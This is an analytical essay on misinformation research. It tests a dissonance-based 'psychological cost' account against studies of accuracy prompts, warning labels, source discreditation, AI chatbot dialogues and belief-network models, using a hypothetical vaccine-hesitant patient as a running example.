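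Someone who speaks against their own apparent interest avoids this doubt. Nyhan's examples are tobacco companies' internal documents on smoking and cancer, and an experiment in which people found an advocate's argument for genetically modified crops stronger after learning that he used to campaign against them. He recommends finding such speakers within the groups that hold a false belief, such as an evangelical climate scientist to address evangelical Christians.

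For Dana, that could be a friend from the group chat who changed her mind and got the shot. Ordinary inference and the psychological cost account both predict that the friend would be persuasive. According to ordinary inference, Dana listens because the friend had no motive to mislead her. According to the psychological cost account, Dana also learns that she would not be alone if she changed her mind. An investigator could compare the friend with an equally trusted stranger who gives Dana the same information. If only trust matters, the two should be equally persuasive.

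## How interventions perform when sorted by psychological cost

Besides sending a friend who has changed her mind, Dana's doctor could try several other ways of making Dana's belief less comfortable. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro expect each of them to reduce misinformation, and many do. But success alone is weak evidence that an intervention works by changing psychological cost. If nobody measured discomfort and a rival account predicts the same result, the intervention may work for some other reason.

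### Reminders about accuracy

The best-tested intervention is the accuracy prompt. In a typical experiment, people see true and false headlines and say how likely they would be to share each one. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group gets a reminder to think about accuracy, such as rating an unrelated headline's accuracy or watching a 30-second video about thinking before sharing. *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* (Pennycook and Rand, 2022) combines all 20 such experiments that their group ran between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 American participants. The table shows average willingness to share, from 0 to 1.

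| | False headlines | True headlines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.341 | 0.396 | 0.055 |
| Prompt | 0.309 | 0.404 | 0.095 |

The intervention reduced willingness to share false headlines by about three points on a hundred-point scale, or 10% of its starting level. The gap between willingness to share true and false headlines, which Pennycook and Rand call *sharing discernment*, grew by about 70%, but that percentage is large only because the gap was tiny to begin with. The effect lasted at least until the end of the session.

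Pennycook and Rand think the prompts work by overcoming inattention. The less plausible a headline seemed to other people, the more a prompt reduced sharing of it (the correlation between a headline's perceived accuracy and the prompt's effect was 0.77). Participants could apparently recognize many of the false headlines once they thought about accuracy. Pennycook and Rand add that prompts will not help with a claim that most of a group believes. A prompt might therefore stop Dana from forwarding a rumour she half doubts, but it would do little about the infertility claim.

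The psychological cost account also predicts less sharing, but these experiments measured what people would share, not how they felt. People were more willing to share headlines that suited their own party, so there was more sharing for prompts to prevent. That could explain why prompts worked better on those headlines, a result that might otherwise seem to favour the psychological cost account because loyalty should make such headlines comfortable.

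Outside researchers have found smaller effects. In *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021) repeated an experiment in which a prompt had nearly tripled discernment about COVID-19 headlines. The prompt made no detectable difference among their first 701 participants (p = .67), so they collected more data, as planned. With 1,583 people, they found an effect about half the original size. This was still weak evidence, because the p value of .017 does not account for testing the data twice, and in a Bayesian analysis the data were only 1.7 times as likely if the prompt worked as if it did not. The prompt had mainly increased sharing of true headlines in the original experiment, but in the replication it reduced sharing of false ones.

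Researchers also disagreed about whether accuracy prompts work on Republicans. People from both sides collaborated on *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), which pools 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 versions of the analysis. But the effect did depend on party when the prompt was a single headline to rate.

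Effects on real platforms are smaller still. *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads* (2024) describes two randomized trials of ads with accuracy reminders, one on 33 million Facebook users. Glauser (2026) reports in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* that users who had shared misinformation before shared 2.6% less of it on Facebook after seeing the ads, and up to 6.3% less on Twitter. The Facebook trial followed people for only an hour, and the Twitter trial for days to weeks.

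A more pointed reminder may have a larger effect. *Good news or bad news?*, an experiment with high school students, used a prompt warning that positive content was especially likely to be false. The students became much less willing to share misinformation, but also slightly less willing to share true information.

Inoculation, which Zhou and Shen prefer to correction, has done worse in the field. In *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) targeted 967,640 Twitter users with either a video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated one. They expected the video about manipulation to reduce how much users shared from unreliable sources, but reported null results.

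### Warning people that misinformation lingers

Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, tested *awareness training*, which means telling people that false information can keep shaping their opinions after a retraction. They used the question of whether cautious or daring people make better firefighters. Their 366 participants read a study in favour of daring firefighters and then learned that it was invented, but 251 of them still leaned further towards daring firefighters than they had at the start.

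Siebert and Siebert divided these 251 people at random into four groups. The table gives their average opinions on a scale from 1 (cautious firefighters do better) to 7 (daring ones do).

| What people received after the retraction | At the start | After the retraction | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Awareness training | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| A request to write arguments for the opposite view | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
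| Three ready-made arguments for the opposite view | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |

Compared with the questionnaire, awareness training removed a little over a third of the false impression (0.44 standard deviations), and the ready-made arguments removed all of it (1.36 standard deviations).

The training also told participants that the invented study should not influence their opinion, so some may have just followed that instruction. The experiment took place in one sitting, typically about 23 minutes long, and the researchers did not measure discomfort. Few participants probably cared enough about firefighters to feel much discomfort.

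The memory account explains these results more easily. If a false explanation stays in people's minds after they learn it is false, a warning should help them discount it, and a competing explanation should help more. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang found something similar in their bus accident experiment, where a warning worked better if people also learned that the passengers were young hockey players. The psychological cost account predicts that both measures will help but not which will help more. This kind of warning also depends on the person accepting the correction, and Dana does not accept it.

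### Telling believers how rare their view is

In the Australian climate survey, the people who most overestimated how many others shared their view were also the least likely to change their opinions. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro infer that telling people the real figure should weaken such beliefs, but the survey did not test this. Believing that others agree may make people less willing to change their minds, or people who are already very sure of something may assume that others agree.

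The mistake may also be hard to correct. Yousif, Aboody and Keil found that repetition of a single source swayed readers even when the researchers told them to pay attention to the sources. Such repetition is common. Harvey and colleagues found that 80% of 90 blogs denying climate change relied on the same person, who was not an expert on the subject, for the claim that polar bears were not endangered. Dana might have read a dozen articles about infertility that all go back to one writer.

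The real figure could change Dana's mind without making her belief less comfortable. Other people's opinions are evidence, so a reasonable person who has overestimated her support should become less confident on learning the truth. An investigator could separate the two explanations by varying whose opinions Dana hears about. She doesn't need the approval of foreign obstetricians, who know a lot about fertility, but she has to live among her neighbours, who know little about it. The obstetricians should influence her more if she is mainly weighing evidence, and the neighbours should influence her more if she is mainly worried about being alone.

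### Asking people to explain how something works

Efstratiou and De Cristofaro recommend showing people the gaps in their understanding. They rely largely on Fernbach and colleagues' finding that people's views became less extreme after they tried to explain policies. Crawford and Ruscio later failed to replicate that finding, so it is a poor basis for a recommendation.

Even the original result would not transfer easily to Dana. A political position can rest on values, so someone who admits they don't understand how a carbon tax works may reasonably keep supporting it. Dana's belief about infertility is a claim about cause and effect, so being unable to explain the mechanism ought to matter more.

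The request could also strengthen her belief. Siebert and Siebert cite research in which people who wrote explanations for a claim held on to it more firmly after a retraction. Chan and colleagues likewise found in a meta-analysis that corrections worked least well when people had first come up with explanations that fitted the misinformation. Dana may begin to doubt her belief if she gets stuck trying to explain how the vaccine prevents pregnancy, but if she produces a plausible story about hormones, she will have another reason to believe it. The psychological cost account allows for both outcomes, but an investigator would need to know beforehand which was more likely.

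### Labels on false posts

Warning labels reduce both belief in false headlines and sharing of them. Glauser describes an experiment by Cameron Martel and David Rand in which more than 14,000 Americans saw true and false headlines. A random half saw fact-checkers' warnings on the false headlines. The labels reduced belief by nearly 28% and sharing by roughly 25%. Among people with little trust in fact-checkers, sharing still fell by more than 16%.

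Labelling some false headlines can also make unlabelled ones seem more accurate, even when those are false too. Pennycook and colleagues found this *implied truth effect* in experiments, and it shrank when they also labelled verified true headlines.

Ordinary inference can explain both findings. Suppose Dana sees 100 posts, of which 40 are false, and fact-checkers label 20 of the false ones. Of the 80 unlabelled posts, 20 are false, so the chance that an unlabelled post is false falls from 40% to 25%. Dana is right to trust unlabelled posts more, but she would be wrong to assume the checkers had read everything. Now suppose the checkers review half of all the posts and label the true ones too. They mark 20 posts as false and 30 as true, leaving 50 unlabelled, of which 20 are false. The chance is back to 40%, so a missing label no longer gives her a reason to trust a post more.

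This calculation doesn't involve discomfort. Discomfort could still affect sharing, because posting something with a public warning is embarrassing whether or not the poster believes the warning. That might be why people who distrust fact-checkers shared fewer labelled headlines.

### Exposing a conflict of interest

Efstratiou and De Cristofaro suggested telling people about the commercial interests of those who spread anti-vaccine claims. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested the general idea with invented news articles. In one, a researcher says that a blood pressure drug also relieves menopause symptoms. Some versions add that the drug's manufacturer funds her work, some add a gynaecologist's statement that the claim is false, and some add both. Each of the 292 participants read five articles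 on different subjects, one in each condition, and then answered questions that required inference.

On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the false claim averaged 6.87 when nobody challenged it and 4.11 when the article never mentioned it. Exposing the source's conflict of interest reduced reliance to 5.17, which closed 62% of that gap. A correction closed 82%, and the two together closed 98%. In a second experiment with 564 people, exposing a conflict of interest worked whether the source was an individual or a media outlet. It also made participants less inclined to believe new claims from the same source.

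All the challenges told readers to disregard the claim, so some of the effect may again come from readers following instructions. The challenge came immediately after the claim, and the questions followed within minutes. Ecker and colleagues suspect the effect could fade because people tend to forget where they heard things.

Other results are mixed. Barnes and colleagues found that revealing a scientist's conflict of interest or past fabrication of data reduced belief in misleading claims as much as disputing the claims did, but calling the scientist sloppy had no effect. Wood and colleagues found that discrediting people who spread misinformation about vaccines did not reduce misperceptions. Discrediting people Dana admires may therefore not help her doctor persuade her, because she may take it as an attack on herself.

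Ordinary inference predicts most of this, including the doubts about new claims, because a source with a motive to mislead is worse evidence on any related subject. Discomfort could also be involved. Efstratiou and De Cristofaro say that exposing the source makes the false belief less comfortable to hold. Ecker and colleagues speculate that it makes the correction less uncomfortable to accept, perhaps because Dana could blame the writer for deceiving her. They did not measure discomfort, and either change would produce the same answers.

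### Changing how groups see each other

Evidence on relations between groups mostly concerns attitudes. In studies that Efstratiou and De Cristofaro review, researchers showed American partisans how the other party really viewed them. The partisans then became less likely to think their opponents only wanted to obstruct them, and their attitudes towards the other party improved. In other experiments, with groups such as Americans and Iranians or Israelis and Palestinians, people dehumanized a group more if they thought it dehumanized them, and less if they learned that it admired them.

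Efstratiou and De Cristofaro expect such changes to make misinformation about the other side less comfortable to believe. That is plausible, but those results do not show it. A Democrat who dislikes Republicans less might still believe a false story about them. If belief did fall, simple inference would also explain it, since people who see the other side as reasonable would judge an ugly rumour about it less likely to be true.

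The psychological cost theory makes no clear prediction about Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment on opposing views, which had 1,652 participants. The posts could have made false beliefs less comfortable by reaching people in an echo chamber, or more comfortable by feeling like an attack. Conservatives moved further right, especially those who did not unfollow the account sharing the posts. That fits the attack explanation, but the theory could also have explained a shift toward moderation.

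Another Twitter experiment gives more direct reason to worry. Mosleh and colleagues used accounts that looked like ordinary people's to correct users who had shared false news. Afterwards the users retweeted lower-quality and more partisan news, and their language became more toxic. They may have reacted defensively, or a public rebuke from a stranger may have made them think about the argument instead of accuracy, which would fit the inattention account. The relationship between the two people seems to matter. Margolin and colleagues found that Twitter users were about 2.5 times as likely to accept a fact-check from someone if the two followed each other, though people who follow each other probably agree more to begin with.

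### AI dialogues

A chatbot can answer the particular reasons a person gives for a belief, which a label or an article cannot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. An AI model then argued against those reasons, persuasively but respectfully. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) describes the reduction as large and durable.

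An average does not show how individuals responded. If 100 people are each 80% sure of a conspiracy theory, a fall of a fifth brings the average to 64%. Everyone might have become slightly less sure, or 20 people might have abandoned the theory while the other 80 stayed just as sure. The first pattern would suggest that evidence weakens the belief in nearly everyone, while the second would fit an account in which most people find a belief too psychologically hard to give up.

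Later work has narrowed down why the conversations succeed. In a follow-up that Rani and colleagues describe, a chatbot told to persuade people without presenting counterevidence had no effect, so a respectful conversation is not enough. A private exchange with a polite chatbot removes several of the things that, on the psychological cost account, protect a false belief. Nobody insults Dana's friends, nobody she knows is watching, and she is free to stop. If these conditions were the main reason the conversations succeed, the chatbot should have helped even without facts.

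The facts could still work by causing discomfort. A chatbot that explains the cases in Dana's article gives her a complete correction, which, on the dissonance account, should make her belief less comfortable. But ordinary inference predicts the same success more simply, since she hears good evidence on exactly the points that had convinced her and changes her mind.

Changing a belief is also different from teaching someone to judge claims. Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Participants rated an item, discussed it with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, rated it again, and then judged new items alone. Talking to the chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 21%, but by the fourth week their accuracy on the new items was 15.3% lower than at the start, especially on fakes.

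Rani and colleagues conclude that relying on AI may erode people's own ability, but their results are less clear. The decline appeared in the tests that participants took right after talking to the chatbot, while their unaided ratings before each conversation did not change significantly over the month. Participants may have been tired or stopped trying once the help was gone, rather than lost a skill. The tests after the conversations also had only a few new items each. Depending on the chatbot was a sensible strategy because it was unusually reliable, as the researchers had removed the six items out of 55 that it got wrong.

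AI fact-checking is less dependable outside a laboratory. Glauser cites a study in which two chatbots, Perplexity and Grok, largely agreed with X users' notes on misleading posts, but rated as true 21% to 28% of the posts that the notes marked as misleading. AI fact-checking is particularly weak on breaking news. A chatbot that argues confidently for a false claim could presumably persuade people of that too.

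### What plain evidence means for the account

Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) report in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity* that accurate information can produce large and lasting change even in beliefs that should be psychologically hard to give up, such as conspiracy theories and beliefs central to a political party. Many people who hold such beliefs may never have heard a good answer to their reasons.

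This does not refute the psychological cost account, because evidence is one thing that makes a false belief uncomfortable. Dana's weights originally totaled 10 for her belief and 6 against it. Suppose a chatbot explains the cases in the article, which reduces the article's weight from 2 to 0, and answers her doubts about who paid for the study, which raises the study's weight from 4 to 8. Keeping the belief would now produce dissonance of 10/18, or 0.56, and dropping it 8/18, or 0.44, so the forecast is that she drops it.

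But we already know that good evidence often works, so the account adds something only if it predicts when the *same* evidence will fail. Suppose Dana knows that her friends will read the conversation, and this raises the weight of their agreement from 3 to 6. Keeping the belief would then produce dissonance of 10/21, or 0.48, and dropping it 0.52, so the account predicts that she will keep it. Ordinary inference predicts no difference, because whether her friends read the conversation is not evidence about a vaccine.

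An investigator could test this by telling a random half of participants that people they knew would see the conversation. All participants would need to report their final beliefs in private, because those with an audience might otherwise say what their friends wanted to hear instead of what they believed.

### Two other ways of sorting interventions

Kozyreva and colleagues (2024) sort interventions into nine types by what the people running them do, such as adding a label or slowing down sharing. This grouping is convenient for campaign planners and does not depend on a theory of why people believe false claims. *Disagreement as a way to study misinformation and its effects* (Hodel and West, 2025) regroups the nine types by what each one gives the recipient. The last column of the table adds the nearest condition in Efstratiou and De Cristofaro's classification.

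| Intervention type | What the recipient gets, according to Hodel and West | Nearest psychological cost condition |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts; friction, such as a pause before sharing; lateral reading, or checking a claim against other sources | Time, and encouragement to gather evidence | Attention to accuracy |
| Media literacy tips | Better methods and more ability to judge | None |
| Inoculation | Mostly the knowledge that others disagree | None |
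| Warning and fact-checking labels | Mostly the knowledge that others disagree | Correction that leaves gaps |
| Source-credibility labels | Mostly the knowledge that others disagree | None directly |
| Social norms | Mostly the knowledge that others disagree | Learning that one's view is rare |
| Debunking | Knowledge of disagreement if it only states the truth, evidence if it explains | Incomplete or complete correction |

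Hodel and West want researchers to study disagreement instead of misinformation. They argue that learning of a disagreement gives people a reason to change their minds only if they think the other side is better placed to know. Dana already knows that most doctors disagree with her. If she thinks drug companies have misled those doctors, she can reasonably keep her belief. Hodel and West therefore suspect that inoculation, both kinds of label and appeals to social norms may be less effective than the rest.

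The evidence on labels goes against Hodel and West, since Martel and Rand found that labels reduced sharing even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. If those people shared less only to avoid embarrassment, though, Hodel and West could still be right about belief. Their grouping also gives inoculation too little credit, because inoculation shows people how a misleading argument works as well as telling them that somebody rejects it.

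The disagreement framework is more useful when the goal is to get people vaccinated rather than to change their minds. Hodel and West ask how people who still disagree with the government's advice could be motivated to get vaccinated, and suggest appealing to shared aims such as saving lives. Dana might get the shot to protect her sister's baby while still having doubts. In Festinger's arithmetic, the 5 points attached to her refusal would then count against her belief. Keeping the belief would produce dissonance of 11/16, or 0.69, compared with 0.31 for dropping it, so her belief might change to match her behaviour. The 39-laboratory replication found only small changes of opinion, which is a reason not to count on this, but she would be vaccinated either way.

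Hodel and West also hope to measure disagreement automatically. They scored the negative language in about 1,000 letters a year to the *New York Times* from 1950 to 2022 and found that it has risen since 2006. Negative language is a rough measure of disagreement, because people can be angry about something they all agree on. A measure of disagreement would also detect little in Dana's group chat, where everyone holds the same false belief.

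The table below compares the predictions of the psychological cost account with the results. The 2022 classification does not include AI dialogues, so the prediction for them is based on its entries for complete corrections and deliberative conversation.

| Measure | Predicted effect on misinformation | Result | Strength of the evidence | Rival that predicts the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | Decrease | Willingness to share false headlines fell by 10% in surveys; sharing fell by 2.6% to 6.3% on platforms | Strong for a small effect on sharing; weak for firmly held beliefs | Inattention |
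| Awareness training | Decrease | Removed over a third of a false impression within one session | Limited: one experiment on a low-stakes subject | Memory |
| Telling believers their view is rare | Decrease | The Australian survey found the misperception but did not try to correct it | Weak | Ordinary inference |
| Asking for an explanation | Decrease | Less extreme positions at first, then failed replications | Weak | Ordinary inference |
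| Warning labels | Decrease, but less than with a full explanation | Belief fell by nearly 28% and sharing by about 25%; unlabelled false posts can seem truer | Good for labelled posts; limited for the side effect | Ordinary inference |
| Exposing a conflict of interest | Decrease | Closed 62% of the gap alone and 98% with a correction | Moderate: two experiments with invented news and no delay | Ordinary inference |
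| Correcting beliefs about the other side's hostility | Decrease in misinformation about that side | Attitudes towards the other side improved | Weak for misinformation | Ordinary inference |
| Exposure to opposing views | Decrease if it opens an echo chamber, increase if it feels hostile | Conservatives became more conservative | Moderate for ideology; none for false beliefs | None clearly |
| AI dialogues | Decrease | Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about a fifth, but only when the chatbot gave facts | Good for changing a belief; weak for teaching judgment | Ordinary inference |

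## Whether psychological cost can be measured in advance

If the only sign of a belief's psychological cost is whether people keep it, nothing they do could disprove Efstratiou and De Cristofaro's account. Whether Dana keeps or drops the infertility claim, her choice would count as the one with the lower psychological cost. The account could still be true, but this circularity stops it from predicting anything. An investigator can avoid the problem by measuring the psychological cost before the correction.

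Because people can reduce dissonance in many ways, the theory's defenders have another way to explain away failed tests, which is one reason Sleegers and colleagues call the theory underspecified. They also suspect that critics judged their 39-laboratory replication by its result, and ask whether anyone would have complained about the pandemic or the length of the essays if the replication had succeeded. To be testable, a forecast has to specify which belief Dana will change, not just that she will reduce her dissonance.

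Vaidis and Bran divide the dissonance process into three steps: an inconsistency, the discomfort it causes, and whatever the person does about the discomfort. Researchers have mostly observed the third step and inferred the second from it. Vaidis and Bran call this inference a logical error. It is like inferring that people are hungry because they are eating. Vaidis and Bran want researchers to create conflicts of several sizes, measure how large and important each one is to the participant, and measure the discomfort separately.

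### Asking about discomfort and importance

The simplest way to measure psychological cost is to ask people how they feel. Vaidis and Bran describe experiments by Elliot and Devine, who asked participants how uncomfortable, uneasy and bothered they were. Participants reported discomfort before they changed their attitudes and less of it afterwards. But psychologists still disagree about whether guilt, anger or surprise should count as dissonance, and Vaidis and Bran think the field lacks a reliable questionnaire.

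A badly worded question about dissonance can measure dislike of the topic instead. Dalege and van der Does (2022), in *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs*, surveyed Americans about childhood vaccines and genetically modified food, and asked how at ease, unbothered and comfortable they felt. The answers correlated weakly with how inconsistent people's beliefs were (0.06 to 0.20) and more strongly with whether they disliked the vaccines or the food (about 0.45). Dana might say that vaccines make her uncomfortable because she thinks they are dangerous, and an investigator could mistake her fear for doubt.

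Another difficulty is that Dana can't report how a correction feels until she has heard it. An investigator could first correct something small, such as an error about one woman in the article, and use Dana's discomfort to predict how she will respond to the large study.

Importance is easier to measure beforehand, and the survey participants seemed to have some insight into their own beliefs. The beliefs they rated as important to their view of safety tended to be those most closely tied to that view across all their answers. But people may not know, or may not want to admit, how much their friends influence them. The importance of the subject is also not enough for a forecast. Dana cares about having children, which makes the conflict worse whether she ends up doubting the claim or the study, so the investigator needs a separate rating for each belief she might give up.

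### Loyal answers and paid answers

Any questionnaire relies on people reporting what they believe. In *expressive responding*, people state a belief to show loyalty to a group, whether or not they hold it. Dana's friend might tick "vaccines cause infertility" to express distrust of the government.

Expressive responding can make the psychological cost account look right when it is wrong. Suppose 200 patients say they believe the claim, 100 with strong ties to a group that shares it and 100 with weak ties. Of the strongly tied patients, 40 don't believe the claim and say they do only to show loyalty. A correction convinces half of the sincere believers with strong ties and half of those with weak ties, while the 40 loyal patients don't change their answers. Afterward, 70 strongly tied patients still say they believe the claim, compared with 50 weakly tied patients, even though the correction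 worked equally well on sincere believers in both groups.

| | Sincere believers before | Sincere believers after | Patients who still state the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Weak ties | 100 | 50 | 50 |

An investigator comparing 70 with 50 would conclude that group ties protect false beliefs, even though the correction worked equally well among sincere believers in both groups. Other measures, such as how important people say a subject is to them, can also mislead. A patient who never believed the claim may say that the subject is extremely important to her, yet feel little when her doctor corrects it.

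Researchers can discourage such answers by paying for correct ones. *Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 Americans, some of whom could earn up to a dollar for judging political headlines correctly. In the first experiment, payment reduced by 31% the tendency to believe headlines that favoured one's own party over those that favoured the other. Paid participants accepted 52% of the true headlines that favoured the other side, compared with 38% for unpaid participants. But payment had no clear effect on belief in false headlines in either of the first two experiments.

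The paid participants might have stopped showing loyalty, thought harder, or guessed what fact-checkers would say. To address the last possibility, Rathje and colleagues replaced the payment with a short text about the value of accuracy for some people in the fourth experiment. Belief in the other side's true headlines rose from 35% to 44%, compared with 49% for paid participants. But the researchers also promised the people who read the text feedback on their accuracy, so some may still have tried to guess the official answer.

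Paying people for correct answers may have less effect when the claims are new to them. *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives* describes a study of 350 online workers who judged 20 politically charged research findings, half of which the researchers had reversed. Half the workers could earn ten cents for each correct answer, but partisan belief persisted.

Paying for correct answers can help identify people who don't mean what they say, but it can't measure the psychological cost of giving up a sincere belief. If Dana sincerely believes the claim, she will also think it is the answer that earns the money, so raising the payment gives her no reason to change her answer.

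### Models that compute the outcome

Another approach is to write down a person's beliefs and the links between them, then calculate which belief should change. Shultz and Lepper (1996), in *Cognitive dissonance reduction as constraint satisfaction*, built a computer model that treats these links as constraints, since some beliefs support each other and others conflict. The program searches for the set of beliefs that leaves the fewest strong constraints unmet.

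Each cognition has a value, positive if the person accepts or likes something and negative if not. Links between cognitions are positive if they support each other and negative if they conflict. Shultz and Lepper, in *Consonance Network Simulations of Arousal Phenomena in Cognitive Dissonance*, give this definition:

dissonance = −(sum over all links of link × first cognition × second cognition) / number of links

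The program repeatedly picks cognitions at random and nudges them towards consistency. It multiplies each nudge by 0.5 if the cognition is easy to change and by 0.01 if it is hard. The researchers therefore set resistance to change before running the program, and they kept the same values across their simulations.

The model has been applied to a 1978 experiment in which people wrote essays in favour of pardoning Richard Nixon, which nearly all of them opposed. Participants had taken a pill they thought was inactive, but some of the pills contained a sedative or an amphetamine. In a simplified calculation, the attitude starts at −0.5 and the essay at +0.5, and the link between them is 0.5 if the writer had a lot of choice and 0.1 if not. The sedative multiplies all three numbers by 0.5 and the amphetamine by 1.5.

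| Pill | Dissonance with high choice | Dissonance with low choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sedative | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Inactive | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| Amphetamine | 0.42 | 0.08 |

People's attitudes changed in much the same pattern as in the simulation. They hardly changed with the sedative, and with the amphetamine they changed even when people had little choice. But Shultz and Lepper already knew these results when they designed the simulation. The experiment also had only 60 participants in six groups, and its effect of choice did not appear in the much larger replication, so the model's close fit to that effect counts for little.

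Their rule about what resists change may also fail for misinformation. They generally treat beliefs and behaviour as hard to change and attitudes as easy. But when Donald Trump's statements were corrected, his supporters changed their beliefs and kept their attitude toward him, remaining just as willing to vote for him.

*Opinion Polarization in Human Communities Can Emerge as a Natural Consequence* (Zafeiris, 2022) uses a rule that an investigator could apply to questionnaire answers. Attitudes run from −1 to 1, and the chance that an attitude changes is 1 minus its distance from zero. If Dana rates the infertility claim at 0.9 and her doctor at 0.4, her view of the claim has a 10% chance of changing and her view of the doctor has a 60% chance. The rule gives a definite forecast, but Zafeiris applied it to simulated people. Ordinary inference would also lead us to expect people to give up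 whatever they are less sure of.

One of these models predicted that a hard choice between two unattractive options would mainly make people like the chosen one more, while a hard choice between two attractive options would mainly make them like the rejected one less. Traditional dissonance theory predicted only that the ratings would move apart. Shultz, Léveillé and Lepper (1999), in *Free choice and cognitive dissonance revisited*, asked 13-year-olds to choose between posters and found the pattern the model had predicted. Such models can therefore make new predictions that prove correct, but liking a poster is very different from believing that a vaccine is harmful.

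Simulations with language models can need a lot of adjustment to fit the results of a real experiment. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), researchers tried to reproduce a 1956 experiment on choosing between products. The simulated participants kept becoming suspicious of the company and the experimenter, so the researchers gave them a memory of finding the experimenter trustworthy. Someone forecasting Dana's response could not remove her suspicions that way.

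### When Dana's claim should fall

Belief-network models borrow their mathematics from the physics of magnets. A magnet contains many tiny spins that influence each other, and it tends to settle where its *energy* is low, meaning that the spins fit together well. In a belief network, energy stands for dissonance:

energy = −(sum over pairs of link × first belief × second belief) − (sum over beliefs of outside pressure × belief)

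Beliefs that fit together lower the energy, and so do beliefs that agree with outside pressure. Let C be +1 if Dana accepts the infertility claim and −1 if she rejects it, and let A be +1 if she trusts health authorities and −1 if she doesn't. Her identity as a member of her group of friends stays at +1. The claim conflicts with trusting the authorities (a link of −1) and fits her group identity (a link of 1.5). Outside support for trusting the authorities is 0.5, and a correction pushes against the claim with strength b. These numbers are invented. They give:

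energy = C × A − 1.5 × C − 0.5 × A + b × C

| Dana's position | Energy | Energy with the group link halved |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the claim, distrusts the authorities | b − 2 | b − 1.25 |
| Drops the claim, trusts the authorities | −b | −b − 0.75 |
| Keeps the claim, trusts the authorities | b − 1 | b − 0.25 |
| Drops the claim, distrusts the authorities | 3 − b | 2.25 − b |

Without a correction, Dana is most comfortable keeping the claim and distrusting the authorities. With a correction of strength b, she is more comfortable dropping the claim and trusting them if −b is less than b − 2, or b exceeds 1. If her link to the group is halved from 1.5 to 0.75, the correction only has to exceed 0.25, a quarter of the strength needed before.

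Dana may still not reach the better position if she changes one belief at a time. With b at 1.2, her energy is −0.8, compared with −1.2 at the better position, but changing either belief alone would raise it to 0.2 or 1.8. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of related models, calls such traps *jammed states*. She would drop the claim while still distrusting the authorities only if the correction exceeded 2.5.

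Her doctor could avoid this problem by first building Dana's trust in the authorities. If outside support for them rose above 1, Dana would start to trust them while still believing the claim, and a correction just stronger than 0.5 would then be enough to change her mind. Under Gershman's account of ordinary inference, it also makes sense to start with the assumptions that protect a belief, so success with this order would not show which of the two explanations is right.

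Real people don't always settle in the most comfortable position. In the model that Dalege and van der Does use, the probability of each position is proportional to e^(−β × energy). They call β *interdependence* and think it rises when people pay attention to their beliefs. If β is 1, Dana's chance of keeping the claim falls from 66% to 47% when b rises from 0.8 to 1.2. If β is 3, it falls from 78% to 24%. The same correction can therefore produce a gradual change in an inattentive person and something close to a tipping point in an attentive one.

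Influence from other people can produce a similar threshold. In simulations that the review describes, someone with a consistent set of beliefs was unlikely to adopt a rival set until enough of their contacts held it, and then the chance rose sharply. To look for a threshold in real people, an investigator would need to vary the strength of the correction and follow each person separately, because if people changed their minds suddenly but at different strengths, the group average would still change smoothly.

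The group link strongly affects this forecast, and there is no agreed way to set it. *Evaluating internal and external dissonance of belief dynamics in social systems* (2024) points out that models often assume people would rather settle conflicts among their own beliefs than conflicts with other people, and calls that assumption debatable.

### Forecasts of real beliefs

Dalege and van der Does tried to estimate the links between beliefs from data. They followed 979 Americans who had at least some doubt about the safety of childhood vaccines or genetically modified food. Four times over about a month, participants reported their moral beliefs on the subject and what they thought doctors, their own families and other groups believed. Most also read a message about safety.

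The researchers set the strength of the link between each pair of answers by how closely the two correlated after controlling for all the others. They then multiplied that strength by the gap between a person's two answers. Suppose the link between "vaccines benefit children" and "scientists think vaccines are safe" is 0.2. If Dana rates the first 2 out of 7 and the second 6, the pair adds 0.2 × 4, or 0.8, to her dissonance.

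People with more dissonance before the message changed their beliefs more by the end of that session (a correlation of 0.24). For change over the next ten days or so, the correlation was only 0.13. Dissonance therefore accounted for about 6% of the differences in how much people changed at first, and less than 2% later. In a direct comparison for the first period, ignoring the links and just adding up the gaps reduced the correlation from 0.22 to 0.16.

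The model did not predict the direction of change, which matters most to Dana's doctor. About 38% of participants became more sceptical on average. Among those who already had a negative view of vaccines, people with more dissonance moved further against them, although that group had only 43 people. Dalege and van der Does suggest that people took whichever route to consistency was easiest, but they did not measure ease in advance, so the explanation is again circular.

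Careless answers could also produce the main result. Someone who ticks boxes almost at random will seem to have conflicting beliefs and to change her mind when asked again. Dissonance predicted change during the session equally well among people who had read no message, which fits this explanation. But people might also reconsider their beliefs just because they are answering questions about them.

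Two answers can also move together without either belief influencing the other. *Anchored and Propagated Updating Within Pseudoscientific Belief Systems* raises this problem for pseudoscience, where a general openness to unfounded claims may explain many beliefs. Dalege and van der Does removed stable differences between people before estimating the links, which helps, but a passing mood could still shift several answers at once.

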